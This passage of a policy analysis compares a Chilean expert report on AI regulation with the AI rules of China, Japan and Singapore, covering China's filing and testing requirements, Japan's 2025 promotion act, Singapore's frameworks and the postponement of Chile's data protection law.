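Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara had also wanted to leave penalties to the sectors and pay special attention to the state. But they had advised against a framework law, and the replacement is still one, as Lincolao had described it to Gómez (2026), in *Ximena Lincolao*. The similarities don't show that the three influenced the replacement, since the minister had named the United States and Singapore as examples to follow.

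Experts interviewed for Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (2026) warned that the government must reduce bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. If the AI law contains no penalties of its own, protection depends on other laws. The most important of these for automated decisions is the data protection law, Law 21.719. It was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, but in November Congress approved a postponement to 15 October 2027, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026).

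Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) describes an earlier version of the postponement that would have delayed the law until December 2027 without changing its substantive duties. El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) reports that, under the approved version, the government will appoint the data protection agency's council early and expects the agency to set criteria for applying the law before October 2027.

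The delay is awkward for both approaches because the original bill's supporters planned for this agency to impose the penalties, and the 2025 report relies on the same law to deal with bias in training data.

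## China and other Asian models in his comparison of AI laws

Aránguiz Villagrán studied in Shanghai, but no article, chapter, talk or interview of his on Chinese law or AI regulation is documented, though one may well exist given the subject of his doctoral project. His only documented text discussing Chinese AI rules is the 2025 report. Because it is joint work, readers cannot tell from it whether the passage on China draws on what he learned there.

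The passage relies on one source, a 2025 survey of AI governance in the Asia-Pacific region by P. Morales for the library of Chile's Congress. It cites no Chinese rule directly. Centro de Innovación UC's *Regulación de IA en Chile* (2024) also has a section on China, but the 2025 report cites that study only for its views on Chile.

### Flexible and rigid

Amunátegui and colleagues present China as a country that regulates AI without a framework law. They describe its approach as flexible, with binding rules for the applications that lawmakers consider most important. Their examples are the interim measures on generative AI, labelling rules in force since September 2025, and three national standards that took effect that November. The standards cover data annotation, training data and the basic security of generative AI services. Amunátegui and colleagues call this model "hard law" and write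 that it tends to produce fragmented and rigid legislation.

China's approach can be both flexible and rigid, because it is flexible for the regulator and rigid for companies. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and China had binding rules on generative AI by August 2023. A company, however, has to comply with every rule that covers its product. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also finds the law fragmented but adaptive.

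China's rules are fragmented because the authorities write a separate set for each application, not because the rules are "hard law". That term only means binding law, and the EU's AI Act is hard law too.

Chile would find this speed difficult to copy. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issues most of these rules together with ministries, without a vote in the legislature. The three authors want Chile to amend sectoral statutes wherever AI exposes a gap, and each amendment would have to pass Congress. Chile could end up with similarly fragmented rules but little of the speed, except where regulators can act under their existing powers.

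The best-known Chinese rules are also not sectoral in the paper's sense, because they cover types of technology and apply across shopping, news and education. The CAC is usually in charge of them. China does have sectoral rules, though. Wang and colleagues study autonomous driving and financial AI, where local pilot projects came before national standards. These two fields would have been better examples for the Chilean proposal.

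### What the Chinese rules require

The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They cover services that recommend, rank or filter content, and platforms that use algorithms to assign work. Providers must tell users about the algorithm, explain its basic principles and let them turn off personalised recommendations. They may not design models to encourage addiction, or use what they know about customers to charge them unreasonably different prices.

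Since January 2023, separate rules have covered "deep synthesis", software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. Providers must verify users' identities and check what users enter and what the software produces. If the software can edit faces or voices, providers must remind users to get consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit.

The August 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. Training data must come from lawful sources and respect intellectual property, and developers must take steps against discrimination. Providers are responsible for the output as if they had produced it themselves. The output must also uphold "core socialist values" and may not, for example, incite people to overthrow the state. Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara do not mention this political purpose, although it explains much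 of how the rules work.

The labelling rules require one label that users can see or hear and another in the file's metadata that identifies the provider and the piece of content. Social networks must check the metadata of uploads and tell users when something is, or may be, AI-generated. A user can ask for a file without the visible label, but the provider must then state the user's responsibilities and keep a record for at least six months.

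### A chatbot from development to release

China's generative AI measures do not apply to a company's chatbot as long as only its own staff use it, though the laws on personal data do. This exemption partly supports the 2025 report's statement that companies in Asia have more freedom than European ones to train their models. But the EU's AI Act also exempts most research and development before release, so the difference is smaller than it seems.

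Before the launch, the company tests its training data and its model. A technical document from February 2024, which preceded the national standard on basic security, set these minimum requirements:

| Test | Sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| People check the training data | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable (3,840) |
| The model answers questions from a test bank | 1,000 questions | At least 90% of answers acceptable (900) |
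| The model faces questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused (285) |
| The model faces questions it should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused (15) |

The last test prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. The three standards of November 2025 are formally voluntary, but a company that ignored them would probably struggle with the next step.

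The company sends its results to the provincial office of the CAC, which reviews them and can test the model itself. Once the national office completes the filing, the company can open the chatbot to everyone. This can take months. Baidu, the Chinese search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, after the authorities approved it.

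After release, the company must label the chatbot's output, publish its filing number and handle complaints. If the chatbot produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model (for example, by further training) and report the matter to the authorities.

### Which services face control before release

The written rules are milder than this practice. They require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning services that let people express opinions in public or could move them to act together. In practice, this includes public chatbots. The provider can do the security assessment itself and submit a report, and the 2022 rules let it file the algorithm up to ten working days *after* the service starts. Control before release comes mainly from a separate filing for generative AI services,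 which 302 services had completed by the end of 2024.

| Service | Main control |
|---|---|
| Chatbot for a company's own staff | No filing under the generative AI measures |
| Public chatbot with its own model | Security assessment, algorithm filing, and the generative AI filing before launch |
| Public app that uses another company's filed model | Simpler registration with the provincial office |
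| Short-video app that recommends content | Security assessment, and algorithm filing within ten working days of launch |

Officially a filing is not a licence, but that matters little to a company that can't launch without one.

Amunátegui and colleagues object that the EU's model forces innovators through a compliance bureaucracy before they can enter the market. They would rather have courts deal with harm afterwards. But a public chatbot faces more official control before release in China than in the EU, which is a problem for the comparison. In the EU, the company offering the chatbot mainly has to disclose that users are talking to a machine, although the developer of the underlying model has further duties. The chatbot would also face more control in China than under the Chilean AI bill, which requires no prior authorisation, according to the science ministry.

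China also classifies services in advance. "Social mobilisation capacity" is a risk category, though it concerns influence on the public more than harm to an individual's rights. China's example therefore supports the claim that a country can regulate AI without a framework law, but not the claim that it can do so without risk categories or control before release.

Aránguiz and his co-authors could have made better use of China's standards on training data. They are surprised that the Chilean bill does not prohibit manipulating the data used to develop AI systems, and they want liability to focus on how developers train their models. Two of the three Chinese standards they list cover training data and its annotation. Chile could check a sample against a published limit, as China does, without adopting the political criteria.

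### Whether the rules encourage innovation

In *Gobernanza de la inteligencia artificial en China*, Juárez Aguilar (2025) argues that Chinese regulation encourages innovation. She starts by asking how to regulate AI without suffocating it, a common question in Latin American legal studies. China has had binding rules specifically for AI since 2022 and is still a world leader. In her account, China first adopted policies to promote the technology and added restrictions later.

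The dates support her, because China's government adopted a national plan for AI development in 2017, almost five years before the rules on recommendation algorithms took effect. The regulator also softened the generative AI measures after consulting on a draft. The draft would have made providers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, and given them three months to retrain a model that had produced prohibited content. The final text requires them to take effective measures to improve the data and drops the deadline.

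But this shows only that strict rules and a strong industry can coexist, not that the rules helped. China also has a huge domestic market, many engineers and generous public funding, and its companies may have succeeded despite the filing system. Clear requirements might make investors more confident, which would be consistent with Juárez Aguilar's argument, but testing and waiting are probably harder for a start-up than for Baidu. Chile has few large AI companies, so it should be careful about drawing lessons from the Chinese companies that coped with the rules.

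### Proposals for a general Chinese AI law

China has no framework AI law but may adopt one. The government put a draft AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, and Chinese scholars have written a Model Artificial Intelligence Law, one of the proposals that Wang and colleagues analyse. If China passed such a law, it would no longer be Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara's main example of a country with binding AI rules but no framework law.

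### Japan

The authors are most positive about Japan, whose model they call particularly favourable to developing and adopting AI, though they think it still has to deal with critical issues in more depth. They describe the model as a pyramid that starts from a philosophy of dignity, diversity and sustainability, which leads to a vision of society, then to principles and finally to regulation. Japan also reviewed its existing laws to find where AI caused serious problems, and the authors recommend that Chile do the same. They date the copyright reform that allows developers to train models on protected works to 2021, but Japan passed it in 2018.

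Japan's AI promotion act of 2025 is a framework law, since it is a single general statute on AI for every field, but they discuss it under a heading about countries "without a framework law". They even write that most of its provisions create a framework for future laws and policies.

The act is very light and has no risk categories. It sets out principles, creates a headquarters led by the prime minister, requires a national plan and tells businesses to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give advice, but it cannot impose fines under the act. The paper states that the act imposes transparency in training and use, which is too strong, because transparency is a principle for government policy and not a specific duty that a company could breach.

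Their approval of Japan is also hard to reconcile with their criticism of the Chilean bill. They object that the bill's first article promises state support for AI without explaining how, and that principles with no practical mechanism do not help resolve disputes. Much of the Japanese act consists of such principles, although the headquarters and the plan give it some practical effect. Japan is a good precedent for a general law without risk categories, which is closer to the replacement text that the Chilean government filed in December 2026 than to their own sectoral scheme.

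### Singapore

Singapore fits the authors' argument best. They report that it has no law directly regulating AI and relies on rules for financial services and data protection, together with a framework for testing AI systems. In January 2024 the government added a framework for generative AI, covering risks such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). These frameworks create no specific duties for developers or users. But Singapore does legislate on narrow problems, and in October 2024 its parliament banned digitally manipulated content that misrepresents candidates during elections.

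Even Singapore has proposed some control before release. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises the financial sector, consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk. KrASIA's *How AI is changing stock trades for retail investors* explains that financial institutions would have to assess the risk of each use of AI before introducing it and keep the remaining risk within their own tolerance. It also notes that Asian economies mostly apply their existing securities rules to AI.

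The guidelines are sectoral, as Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara want, but they also classify risk in advance, which all three consider unworkable. Advance classification is more practical here because each bank assesses a use it already knows, whereas a legislator has to anticipate everyone's uses. Chile's financial market regulator could require the same of banks without a general AI law, if its existing powers allow it.
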